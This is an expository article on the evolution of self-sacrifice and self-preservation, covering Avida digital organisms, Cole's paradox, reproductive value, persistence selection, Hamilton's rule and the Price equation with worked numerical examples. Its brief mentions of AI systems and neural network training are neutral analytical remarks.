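# Lineage-level selection and the evolution of self-sacrifice in digital organisms

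## Digital organisms and the levels at which selection acts

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors and competes with other such programs for space or processing time. Researchers put thousands of these programs together and let them evolve. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023) calls Avida the most widely used software platform for this kind of work. Later generations of programs arise through copying errors and competition, without anyone writing them.

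Some experimenters have given the programming language an instruction that kills any program that executes it. A copying error can insert this instruction into any genome. Under some conditions it spreads, although one would expect selection to remove it at once, since a dead program makes no further copies. In *Suicidal selection*, Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019) used such an instruction to represent programmed cell death, in which a cell uses its own machinery to destroy itself. Darwin described the same difficulty in people in 1871, writing that a man who would rather die than betray his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature".

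Natural selection favors whatever leaves the most copies over time. Whether it favors the individuals that best protect themselves depends on what is copying itself, and individual organisms are only one possibility.

### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the population geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ from one another, the differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. A population evolves while these conditions hold. Fitness usually means the number of copies or offspring that an individual or type is expected to add to the next generation.

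In this scheme, survival is just one of the things, along with reproduction, that determine how many descendants a type leaves. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Lewontin's example is two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After ten hours, the faster strain has doubled 30 times and the slower one 20 times, so the ratio of faster to slower cells has grown about a thousandfold, although no cell has died.

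The conditions also do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so it can be DNA or a list of computer instructions. More importantly here, Lewontin noted that the argument still holds if "individual" is replaced with "gene", "population" or "species", provided that the entities vary, reproduce and pass on their differences.

### Individual, gene, group and lineage

An individual is one organism, such as a deer, a bacterium, or a program running in its own cell of the Avida grid. It persists by staying alive. A gene is a piece of heritable information, which in a digital organism can be as small as one instruction at one place in the genome. Many individuals carry copies of the same gene, so the gene survives the death of any one of them as long as another copy remains.

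A group is a set of individuals that affect one another's survival and reproduction, usually because they live close together. A lineage is an ancestor and all its descendants. The two are easy to confuse because relatives often stay near each other, but members of a lineage may also be scattered among unrelated individuals, so one group may contain many lineages. A group can also break up while every lineage in it continues elsewhere.

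Selection can act in different directions on these entities at the same time. One of Lewontin's examples is a set of gene variants in the house mouse. A male with one copy of such a variant passes it to more than half of his offspring because the sperm that carry it survive better than the others, so selection within these males favors the variant. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, so selection among individuals opposes it. In a small population, a variant that causes sterility may replace the normal gene, and the population then dies out. How common the variants are in wild mice depends on selection at all three levels.

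The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) sets out the terms philosophers of biology use for these roles. A replicator passes on its structure directly when it copies. An interactor interacts as a whole with its environment, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others. A fleet-footed deer, for example, is an interactor, and its genes are replicators. David Hull, who introduced the word "interactor", added that lineages are what evolve as a result. The entry also warns against the common mistake of treating, for example, evidence that selection acts on groups as evidence that groups have adaptations of their own.

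Lineage-level selection occurs when lineages differ in long-run growth or persistence. It can favour a trait that severely harms individuals in the short run, such as the self-killing instruction, but this is visible only when the lineage is considered as a whole. At any given time, one carrier of the instruction is dying, another is living beside it and a third is elsewhere, and each will go on to have a different number of offspring. *There is no fitness but fitness, and the lineage is its bearer* (Akçay and Van Cleve, 2016) treats the fitness that matters in social evolution as an average over all the social, environmental and demographic states that members of a gene lineage experience. A carrier that dies has zero fitness from then on, but the lineage may still do well if the death benefits enough of its other members.

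Over longer timescales, persistence becomes distinct from reproduction. *A chemostat model for evolution by persistence* separates the two by scale, with reproduction referring to how cells or species are replaced and persistence to how long the clones or branches descended from them last. The individuals that live longest do not necessarily belong to the lineages that last longest.

### Behaviour and motive

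Self-preservation is behaviour that raises an individual's chance of survival. Self-sacrifice is behaviour that ends or sharply lowers an individual's survival or reproduction while benefiting others. An act is altruistic, in the evolutionary sense, if it lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's. The harm to the actor can be small or fatal. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its troop but draws the predator's attention to itself, though it usually survives. A sterile worker ant leaves no offspring, but its work helps the queen leave more.

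All of these terms describe effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* states explicitly that whether an act counts as altruistic depends on its consequences for reproduction, regardless of any intentions. Similarly, genes do not try to do anything, and "selfish gene" is a metaphor for the fact that variants which cause more copies of themselves to be made become more common. It is easier to avoid assuming a motive in digital organisms, because one can read the entire program. The processor executes an instruction that kills its carrier in the same way that it executes an addition, and a program that never executes the lethal instruction does not fear death.

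Whether an act counts as altruistic also depends on the period over which its effects are measured. An animal may give up food today and get back more next week, so that its act looks altruistic on the day but benefits it over its lifetime. Such acts need no special explanation. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism recommends lifetime fitness as the measure, but concedes that it is notoriously hard to estimate in animals.

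### How Avida works

Avida descends from Core War, a computer game in which programs competed for control of a simulated memory. The winners tended to be programs that copied themselves, since some copies survived when an opponent destroyed others. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen added mutation by building a version in which the copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction. The programs soon wrote over each other until no working self-copier remained. A year later, Thomas Ray's Tierra solved this by making each program reserve its own memory before writing to it. Charles Ofria, C. Titus Brown and Christoph Adami began Avida in 1993. Most of what follows comes from Ofria and Wilke's *Avida*, with specific settings from *The evolutionary origin of complex features* by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003).

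The world is a fixed number of cells, each holding at most one organism. Lenski and colleagues used a grid of 3,600. Every organism has a genome, which is a circular sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and a virtual processor that executes them in sequence. The processor has a few small stores for numbers and channels for input and output. Any sequence of instructions is a legal program, so a mutated program can still run, even if it does nothing useful. The ancestor that Lenski and colleagues wrote by hand had 50 instructions. Fifteen carried out self-replication, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for new functions to evolve.

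To reproduce, an organism first reserves extra memory. It then runs a loop that copies its genome into that memory, instruction by instruction. Finally, it executes a "divide" instruction, which splits off the copy as a new organism. By default, Avida then resets the parent's processor to its state at birth, so the parent differs little from its offspring apart from its age and any copying errors.

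Mutations occur during copying, at a rate the experimenter chooses. Lenski and colleagues used a rate of 0.0025 errors per instruction copied, plus a 5% chance per genome of a deletion and a 5% chance of an insertion. For a genome of 50 instructions, this gives an average of 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per birth.

On a grid, Avida usually places a new organism in one of the eight cells around its parent or in the parent's own cell, and any organism already there dies, whether or not it has reproduced. By default, organisms die only in this way. The experimenter can have new organisms replace either a random neighbour or the oldest organism nearby. With random replacement, about half of all organisms die before producing any offspring. When the oldest is replaced, the organism that dies is the parent 40% of the time. Reproduction therefore often kills the parent, but its lineage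 does not shrink, because the offspring takes its place.

Ofria and Wilke warn that if no form of death is switched on, the organisms in a population may lose the ability to copy themselves and still persist indefinitely, because nothing removes them. Evolution then stops even though every individual survives.

Organisms compete through the speed at which they execute instructions. Each has a value called merit, and an organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time. In the standard set-up, an organism raises its merit by performing logical operations on numbers it reads from its surroundings. Lenski and colleagues multiplied merit by 2 for the simplest operations and by 32 for the hardest. The new speed takes effect only after the organism divides, when it applies to both parent and offspring in their next round of copying.

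Fitness in Avida is therefore a ratio:

fitness = rate of executing instructions ÷ instructions needed to produce one offspring

Time is measured in "updates", each the period in which the average organism executes 30 instructions. The ancestor in the experiments of Lenski and colleagues needed 189 instructions per offspring, so at average speed it reproduced every 6.3 updates. A mutant with a genome of the same length that spent 20 extra instructions on a calculation that doubled its speed would need 209 instructions per offspring. While rare, it would execute about 60 instructions per update and reproduce about every 3.5 updates, so its fitness would be about 1.8 times the ancestor's. The number of updates per generation differs between experiments. Vostinar and colleagues ran theirs for 60,000 updates, or roughly 2,000 generations.

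A program in the basic set-up cannot defend its cell, and copying itself faster is almost the only way it can leave more copies. A self-killing instruction adds a new way to die, and the experimenter decides whether it also helps neighbouring programs.

### What the experimenter controls

That last choice is the main reason for doing such experiments with programs. Biologists have several competing explanations for why single-celled organisms destroy themselves. The death may help nearby relatives, or it may be a leftover from an earlier environment, a side effect of a gene that is useful for something else, or a malfunction. To separate these explanations in bacteria, researchers would have to remove the benefit to relatives without changing the death itself, over many generations, which Vostinar and colleagues consider difficult with present techniques. In Avida, researchers can remove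 the benefit by changing one number. The control populations had the same instruction, with the same lethal effect on its carrier, but the death left the neighbours' speed unchanged.

The evolutionary record is also complete, so Lenski and colleagues could trace every step from a final program back to its hand-written ancestor. They could then reverse a single mutation in a stored genome and run the program again to see whether a later ability had depended on that mutation. Experiments are also quick to repeat. According to Ofria and Wilke, a desktop computer of the time could run 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations in a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria took more than a decade.

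The drawback of this control is that the experimenter also sets the rules of the digital world, including how much a death helps the neighbours and how a program's relatives are told apart from strangers. These rules may differ from those in nature. An Avida experiment can show that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect under stated conditions, but not that the same cause was at work in the history of any living species.

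Evidence for or against the evolution of self-sacrifice has to come from several sources. Mathematical theory gives the conditions that would have to hold. The best-known example is Hamilton's rule, which weighs the cost of an act against its benefit to relatives. Simulations extend the theory to situations too complex to solve mathematically, though Ofria and Wilke point out that a simulation cannot test the assumptions of a calculation if it merely repeats them. In controlled evolution experiments with digital organisms and robots, mutation and selection shape the behaviour itself. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) lists five Avida studies of cooperation, altruism and kin selection, and six more on how individuals combine into larger ones. Living organisms provide the cases that any theory has to explain, but experiments on them are much harder to control.

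AI systems fit this scheme least well. People decide which models to train, copy and retire, and it is unclear whether the individual should be one running instance, the stored weights from which many instances run, or the series of models that a company builds.

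## How much an individual's own survival is worth to selection

Whether selection favors an organism dying for others depends partly on what the rest of its life would have been worth. In the simplest case, which leaves out relatives and groups, an individual passes on its genes only through its own offspring, so staying alive helps only if it leads to more of them. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole calculated that, in this case, staying alive after breeding is worth almost nothing.

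### Cole's paradox

Cole compared annual plants, which produce seed in their first year and then die, with perennials, which survive and produce seed every year from the first. *Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) quotes Cole's conclusion that an annual species' gain from switching to the perennial habit would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size".

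*Life History Trade-Offs* (2020), a spreadsheet exercise for ecology students, compares a perennial that never dies with an annual. If the perennial has 10 offspring a year, one plant becomes 11 after a year: the 10 young and the parent. An annual with 11 offspring also leaves 11 plants, although the parent is dead. Starting from ten plants, either population reaches 110 after one year, 1,210 after two and 13,310 after three, so never dying adds as much to the perennial's population growth as one extra offspring a year would.

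A foxglove produces hundreds of seeds, so it could presumably make one more by growing slightly smaller roots or leaves. By Cole's arithmetic, nearly every species should produce the extra offspring and die after breeding once. This strategy, called semelparity, is uncommon among animals. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, found reports of it in around 5,000 of the one million named species, or about 0.5%.

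### Adults and newborns

Cole's calculation assumes that every newborn survives to breed. Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by giving young and adults different chances of survival. Let B be the number of offspring an adult has each year, c the chance that a newborn survives to breed the following year, and P the chance that an adult survives to breed again. Each year, a population of perennials then multiplies by

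growth factor = cB + P

The first term counts the surviving young, and the second counts the surviving parents. A type that dies after breeding has only the first term. If it has B′ offspring, it keeps pace when cB′ = cB + P, which gives

B′ = B + P/c

A type that dies after breeding must produce P/c more offspring than one that may survive to breed again. Suppose that a perennial produces B = 10 offspring, each newborn survives to breed with probability c = 0.1, and each adult survives with probability P = 0.8. The perennial's growth factor is 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 = 1.8. The type that dies needs 18 offspring to match this, 8 more than the perennial, because it takes ten newborns on average to produce one breeding adult. If only one newborn in a hundred survived, it would need 80 more. Cole's single extra seed is the special case in which c and P both equal 1.

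Only the ratio of adult survival to newborn survival, P/c, matters. If adults and newborns both have a 10% chance of surviving the year, P/c is again 1, and one extra offspring makes up for the parent's certain death. Danger therefore makes survival worth less only when it falls mainly on adults. Course notes from Brown University contrast deserts, where plants are unlikely to survive from year to year and many are annuals, with the tropics, where perennials are common.

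An exact copy of a piece of software is as durable as the original, so c equals P and one extra copy is enough to make up for the parent's death. This is roughly the situation in Avida, where division leaves parent and offspring nearly alike. One extra copy is a larger proportional increase for a parent that makes few offspring. A plant with ten seeds would have to increase its output by a tenth. A program that survives and makes one copy at a time leaves two programs, so a rival that died on dividing would have to make two copies in the same time.

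Survival can also be worth more than average conditions suggest. Suppose that c alternates between 0.2 in good years and zero in bad ones, so that its average is still 0.1. The type that has 18 offspring and dies goes extinct in the first bad year. The perennial multiplies by 2.8 in a good year and by 0.8 in a bad one, a geometric mean of about 1.5 a year. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez trace this argument to an early model by Murphy, in which adults that live through several breeding seasons insure against a year when all the young die. Later models give less consistent results. Some that include crowding still favour semelparity when young survive well and adults survive poorly, but in others the result depends on which birth or death rates respond to crowding.

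Comparisons between related species can test these ideas, but researchers have so far made them only in marsupials, salmon and their relatives, earwigs, and several families of spiders. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez conclude that the tests support poor adult survival as the explanation for females breeding only once. The main dangers to adults are exhausting breeding migrations, particularly to the deep ocean, and harsh seasons when food runs short.

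### What survival costs

So far, the chance of surviving has been a fixed number. In practice an organism has limited resources, and what it spends on offspring it cannot spend on staying alive. *Life History Trade-Offs* represents this with a share E of resources that goes into reproduction. Fertility is multiplied by E and survival by 1 − E^z, where a low z means that even modest breeding cuts survival sharply. The growth factor becomes

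cBE + P(1 − E^z)

With the same B, c and P as before, the best value of E can be worked out for different values of z:

| z | Best share for reproduction | Growth factor | Chance that the adult survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.76 |

When z is 1, moving effort from survival to seed always gains more than it loses, so the best plant puts all its effort into seed and dies. When z is 2, the last of that effort would lose more than it gains, so a plant does better by keeping some for survival. Even at z = 20, where breeding reduces survival very little, the best plant accepts a slightly higher risk of death than it has to. None of these plants maximises its own chance of survival, because that would require producing no seed.

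*Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* reports a similar result for models in which plants divide energy between growth and seed, trading one for the other at a constant rate. In these models, a single burst of reproduction followed by death is always best. In nature the rate is seldom constant, and Hughes argues from the evidence in plants and animals that breeding once and breeding many times are the ends of a continuum. Selection can therefore adjust, in small steps, how much an organism puts into staying alive.

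### Residual reproductive value

The worth of survival also changes over a lifetime. An organism's residual reproductive value is the reproduction it can still expect after the present round of breeding. Brown University's notes give a life table for a hypothetical species, from which the last column here follows:

| Age | Chance of reaching this age | Offspring at this age | Offspring still to come |
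|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

Take an animal that has just bred at age two. It has an even chance of reaching age three, when it would have 4 more offspring, and a one-in-four chance of reaching age four, when it would have 2 more. Its remaining life is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 offspring. Suppose a mutation gives its carrier two extra offspring at a certain age and then kills the carrier. If the mutation acts at age three, the carrier gains two offspring and loses one expected offspring, so the mutation spreads. If it acts at age one, the carrier loses 5.2 expected offspring, so the mutation disappears.

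In a growing population, future offspring count for less because each later newborn is a smaller share of the total. This hypothetical population grows by about 73% a year. Dividing each future offspring by the growth before its birth reduces the 5.2 at age one to about 2.5. This is one reason fast growth favours early breeding and early death. Hughes lists a high population growth rate among the conditions under which selection favours semelparity in models.

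The ratio P/c is the same quantity in a simpler setting. In the example with 8 extra offspring, an adult that has just bred has a residual reproductive value of 8 newborns. Gleeson (1987) made this connection in *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*, arguing that Cole's result and Charnov and Schaffer's correction are both applications of a theorem that maximising fitness is equivalent to maximising reproductive value.

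Once an individual's residual reproductive value reaches zero, selection no longer favours its survival unless it helps relatives. Brown University's notes give the example of a gene that kills its carriers at 80, which selection cannot remove if all carriers stop reproducing before then. The same reasoning helps to explain how ageing evolves, since harmful effects that appear late in life occur in individuals with little reproduction left.

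Males of some small Australian marsupials stop making sperm when they mature, then mate for long periods without eating or sleeping while their bodies break down muscle for fuel. All the males in a population die at about eleven and a half months. According to Fisher and Salguero-Gómez, hormonal changes at maturity trigger this collapse however often a male has mated, so exhaustion from mating is not the direct cause. They attribute it to competition between males to father young, which can favour such effort even where the environment is not unusually dangerous for adults. Because a male can make no more sperm, he would gain no offspring by surviving for a second year.

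### Three kinds of survival selection

"Survival selection" is any process in which entities that stay alive longer are kept or copied more often than others. Entities can be rewarded for staying alive, copied in proportion to their time alive, or persist without being copied at all. These three forms affect self-preservation differently.

When individuals are rewarded for staying alive, something outside them measures how long each one lasts. An experimenter might run a hundred simulated robots, score each by how long it runs before breaking down, and build the next generation from the ten best. Any behaviour that postpones breakdown raises the score, even if the robot does nothing else. The robots themselves need not persist, since the experimenter can delete them all and keep only the instructions for building the best ones.

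Training can preserve a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, for performing a task unrelated to survival. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) describes training as selection among possible settings of these parameters. At each step, the training procedure measures the error on some examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Larger errors usually produce larger changes, so settings that give good answers last longer. In a network that learns to tell cats from dogs, the surviving parameters are those that classify pictures well, and they do nothing to protect themselves. Training would directly produce self-preserving behaviour only if staying alive improved the network's score.

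An individual that reproduces at a steady rate leaves more offspring the longer it lives, without anyone having to score it for survival. This is why P appears in the growth factor. But individuals can also differ in how fast they reproduce. A program that makes one copy an hour for ten hours leaves 10 copies. Another that makes three an hour and breaks down after four hours leaves 12, and leaves them sooner, so selection favours it despite its shorter life.

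### Persistence without copying

W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist who turned to philosophy, has argued that selection does not require copying. Doolittle's *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019) aims to make sense of the Gaia hypothesis that life regulates conditions on Earth in ways that keep the planet habitable. Evolutionary biologists had objected that natural selection could not have shaped the biosphere, because there is only one and it has no offspring.

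*Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) describes a hypothetical population of things that could last forever and do not reproduce or compete. Accidents destroy some of them, while others happen to change in ways that make them harder to destroy. Over time, the survivors are increasingly those with protective changes, and these changes increasingly explain why they are still there. Hermida and Okasha accept this process as natural selection, although they reject Doolittle's conclusion about the biosphere.

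Suppose there are 1,000 objects, of which half have a 90% chance of lasting each year and half have a 50% chance. After five years, about 295 of the durable objects and 16 of the fragile ones remain, so the durable share has risen from 50% to 95%. But the number of durable objects has fallen because no new ones have appeared, and after fifty years only two or three are left.

Arthur calls a process like this a progressive sieve, after a cylinder with finer and finer meshes that lets only the smallest beads reach the bottom. One pass through the finest mesh would give the same result. Weathering sorts granite the same way, dissolving the softer minerals and leaving quartz sand. To produce something as intricate as an eye, selection has to build on earlier improvements, which requires a continuing supply of variation.

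Arthur illustrates the difference with a lock of 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second will need about 10²⁵ years to find the right phrase. If each correct wheel stays in place once found, the phrase takes at most about ten minutes on average. More attempts barely help the first method, since a billion people making a billion attempts each could expect to find a phrase of only 12 letters. The second method is fast because it keeps every correct letter. In nature, this requires each partial improvement to already last longer than what came before.

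Doolittle answers the sieve objection by saying that the survivors do change. For example, species evolve within a surviving branch of the tree of life, and the branch may become more diverse and so harder to wipe out. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, agree that the idea depends on this change. Without it, they write, selection by survival is "(almost) a tautological observation", since whatever survives has properties that enabled it to survive. Some researchers now study the idea in simulations. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cycles of chemical elements through living things and their surroundings.

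Hermida and Okasha also object that, without reproduction, selection among whole entities can explain why a protective trait is kept or becomes more common, but not how it arose. They borrow a comparison with a school class in which every child is good at music. An entrance exam explains why the class contains these children instead of others, but not how any of them became musical. They further object that with only one entity, such as a single biosphere, there is no set of candidates to select from.

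They add that nobody could tell selection from luck in such a case. If a coin weighted towards heads is tossed once and lands heads, nobody can tell from the result whether the weighting mattered. Similarly, if a biosphere acquires a stabilising feature and then survives, its survival is not enough to show whether the feature made a difference.

Arthur disagrees, arguing that a single entity can accumulate adaptations if its features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and change is slow enough to preserve earlier gains. His example is Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspen stems covering about 40 hectares. New stems sprout within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, and stems on good ground last longer, so the grove gradually takes on a shape that suits its site. Part of this dispute is over the word "Darwinian", but Arthur and Wilkinson consider that label irrelevant to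 whether persistence explains anything. Whatever the process is called, it is still difficult to tell selection from luck in a single history.

The disagreement matters less for individual organisms. Even Arthur excludes a fruit fly, because its genes do not vary during its life. Persistence alone can remove fragile flies, but it cannot give any fly better genes for avoiding danger. When a larger whole does persist and improve, its parts may still be short-lived. Pando's stems die and are replaced, and the nitrogen cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years while the species that drive it have changed.

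We can apply each kind of survival selection to the earlier plants. One type has 10 offspring and an 80% chance of surviving the year, while the other has 20 offspring and always dies. Newborns have a 10% chance of surviving, as before.

| Process | What counts | Type that may survive | Type that always dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying alive | Time each individual lasts | Higher score | Lower score |
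| Copying in proportion to time alive | Breeding adults next year | Multiplies by 1.8 | Multiplies by 2.0 |
| Persistence without copying | Original individuals remaining | 80% remain | None remain |

A reward for staying alive favours self-preservation directly, and if the rewarded designs are copied with variation, it can produce elaborate ways of avoiding death. Persistence without copying also favours individuals that last, but if individuals do not change, it can only select among those already present. Where copying decides the outcome, self-preservation spreads only to the extent that the extra life produces enough extra copies. In this case, the type that always dies takes over.

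## When self-sacrifice can spread: the arithmetic of kin and group selection

The calculations so far have counted only an individual's own offspring. By that measure, it makes no difference whether an animal that can no longer breed lives or dies. Its death can still affect selection if it changes how many offspring others leave and those others carry copies of the gene that led to the death.

### Hamilton's rule

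The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. Let c be the number of expected offspring that an act costs the actor, b the number that it adds to the recipients in total, and r the relatedness between them. A gene for the act becomes more common when

rb − c > 0

*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) divides the benefit of self-sacrifice, b, into two parts. A fraction r goes to copies of the actor's own genes that the recipients inherited from a common ancestor. The remaining 1 − r goes to genes in the same proportions as in the whole population, so it adds individuals without changing any gene's frequency. A gene for self-sacrifice therefore gains rb copies, loses c, and spreads if rb > c.

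Full siblings normally have a relatedness (r) of 1/2, half-siblings 1/4 and first cousins 1/8. Hamilton's model organisms would therefore give up their lives to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins. Clones have an r of 1, but a clone's death still has to add more offspring than it prevents. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* examines the difficult case of acts that reduce the actor's fitness by more than the recipients' combined gain.

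Suppose that an organism kills itself and loses the one offspring it could still expect. Its death releases nutrients to 20 neighbours, each of which has 0.1 more offspring as a result, so c = 1 and b = 20 × 0.1 = 2. If 8 of the neighbours are clones of the dead organism and 12 are strangers, the average r is 0.4, and

0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2

The clones have 0.8 extra offspring between them, which does not make up for the one that was lost. If 12 neighbours are clones, r is 0.6, the net gain is 0.2 offspring, and the gene spreads. The act breaks even at r = 0.5.

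An organism that dies gives up its residual reproductive value, the number of offspring it could still expect to have. If that number were only 0.3, selection would favour the same death once r exceeded 0.15. If it were 2.5, as for the animal in the earlier life table that had just bred at age two, selection would not favour dying for these neighbours even if they were all clones.

When an animal has finished breeding, c is zero, so selection can favour either its death or its survival, depending on which helps its neighbours, even if they are only distantly related to it. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (Hamilton, 1964) describes a study of moths by the biologist David Blest. A predator that finds one camouflaged moth gets better at spotting others, so a moth that lingers after breeding endangers its relatives. A moth with warning colours protects its relatives by lingering,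 because a predator that tastes it learns to avoid the pattern. Blest found that the camouflaged species died sooner after breeding than the species with warning colours, as this reasoning predicts.

For a lethal act to spread, some carriers of the gene must also survive long enough to breed, because a gene that killed all its carriers before they bred would leave none to benefit. Some carriers can breed if, for example, the gene acts at random, late in life or only in certain places. The c and b in the rule are then averages over the occasions on which the gene acts.

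### Relatedness is a statistical association

Relatedness, r, measures how well the actor's genes predict the recipient's, and pedigrees are only a convenient way to estimate it. For a gene that an organism either has or lacks, r is the chance that a carrier's partner has the gene minus the chance that a non-carrier's partner has it.

If 10% of a population carries a gene, in a species with one copy of each gene, a carrier's full sibling has it with probability 0.55. Half the time the two inherited the same parental copy, and otherwise the sibling has the same 10% chance as anyone else. A non-carrier's sibling has it with probability 0.05. The difference is 0.5, which matches the relatedness calculated from the pedigree.

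If 90% of the population carries the gene, a stranger has a 90% chance of carrying it, whether it meets a carrier or a non-carrier. Here r is zero, so helping strangers does not make the gene more common. Programs in an Avida population may share nearly all their instructions and still have an r of zero, because r depends only on the differences between them. A recipient can also be less likely than average to carry the gene, which makes r negative. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, credits this insight with opening the way to a theory of spite, in which selection favours harming others at a cost to oneself.

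### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that makes this argument exact. Each individual has a score z, which is 1 if it carries the gene and 0 if it does not, so the average score z̄ is the share of the population that carries the gene. An individual's number of offspring is w, and the population average is w̄. Δz is the average score of an individual's offspring minus its own score.

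To get the average score in the next generation, we weight each parent's offspring by their number, which gives E[w(z + Δz)]/w̄, where E means the average over all parents. Subtracting z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of the product wz minus w̄z̄. It measures selection, and is positive when carriers have more offspring than non-carriers. E(wΔz) measures changes during transmission, such as mutation, and is zero if all offspring are exact copies.

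The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it cannot be used to predict anything without further information about who has how many offspring. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that the footballer's answer is useful to a child learning what the game is about.

To reach Hamilton's rule, *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* adds a straight-line description of fitness:

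w = a − cz + bz′ + error

Here a is a baseline, and z′ is the average score of the individual's social partners. If the line is the best fit to the data, the errors are uncorrelated with z, so

Cov(w, z) = −c Var(z) + b Cov(z′, z)

Var(z) is the variance of the score, a measure of how much individuals differ. Writing r for Cov(z′, z)/Var(z), and leaving out mutation, turns the Price equation into

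w̄Δz̄ = (rb − c) Var(z)

As long as some individuals carry the gene and others do not, the variance is positive and the gene becomes more common exactly when rb exceeds c. As before, r is the difference between carriers' and non-carriers' partners.

### Selection within and between groups

Price's covariance can also be divided by group. For groups of equal size, let W be a group's average number of offspring and p its share of altruists. Then

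Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, p) + average of Cov(w, z) inside each group

Cov(W, p) shows whether groups with more altruists produce more offspring. The average inside the groups shows how altruists do against their own group-mates.

Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80% altruists and the other with 20%. If p is the fraction of altruists in a group, each altruist has 0.8 + p offspring and each selfish individual has 1 + p. Everyone therefore has more offspring in a group with more altruists, but altruists always have 0.2 fewer than selfish individuals in the same group.

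| | 80% group | 20% group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Offspring per selfish individual | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 128 | 20 | 148 |
| Selfish individuals in the next generation | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Altruists' new share | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

The altruists' share falls within both groups, but their overall share rises from 50% to 52.9% because the group with most of the altruists grows to 164 members, while the other grows only to 116. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) describes the same pattern in microbes that release a useful substance. Free-riders become more common within every group, but groups with more producers can outgrow the rest.

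The Price equation gives the size of each effect. The groups average 1.64 and 1.16 offspring, each 0.24 from the overall average of 1.4, and their shares of altruists are each 0.3 from 0.5. The between-group effect is therefore 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. Within each group, altruists have 0.2 fewer offspring than non-altruists, so the within-group effect is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032. The total is 0.04, and dividing by 1.4 gives 0.0286, the rise in the altruists' share from 50% to 52.9%.

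Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The variance of the score in the whole population is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which 0.3² = 0.09 is between groups. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that relatedness equals the between-group fraction of the variance, so r = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. One altruist raises its group's p by 0.01, which gives 100 members 0.01 more offspring each, so b = 1. The cost c is 0.2. Then rb − c = 0.16, and multiplying this by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.04.

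An altruist belongs to its own group and gets 0.01 of its gift back, so its net sacrifice, c, is 0.19. If we count only the other 99 members, b falls to 0.99 and r to about 0.354, and rb − c is still 0.16.

The gain lasts only if altruists stay concentrated. If the two groups kept growing without mixing, the altruists' overall share would rise to about 60% in the fifth generation and then fall as selfish individuals took over the larger group from inside. If the two groups instead mixed completely after one generation and split into two identical halves, r would be zero, and the share would drop from 52.9% to 49.4% in the next generation. For altruism to persist, new groups must keep forming in which altruists are mostly with other altruists.

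Since both methods divide the same covariance, Gardner concludes that the long dispute over whether kin selection or group selection explains altruism was largely about nothing. *Controversy in Evolutionary Theory* (2018) cautions that two formally equivalent descriptions may not be equally good accounts of the causes. For example, one herd of deer might have 80% fast runners and another 20%. If fast deer have 1.2 offspring, slow deer have 1, and no deer affects any other, Price's division still assigns 36% of the change to selection between herds, because one herd has more fast deer. A positive between-group part therefore does not show that group members help one another.

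### When relatives compete for the same space

In the example, the more altruistic group could turn its extra offspring into a larger share of the population. If each group's land could support only 100 individuals, the groups would instead contribute 78 and 17 altruists, and altruists' overall share would fall from 50% to 47.6%. The amount of help and r would be the same as before, but the extra offspring would only crowd out their own neighbours.

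Hamilton expected altruism to be most common in what he called viscous populations, in which organisms stay close to their birthplace and so live among relatives. But relatives that live close together also compete with each other. A computer simulation by David Sloan Wilson and colleagues in 1992 suggested that this competition exactly cancels the advantage altruism gains from living among relatives. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) then showed mathematically why this can happen.

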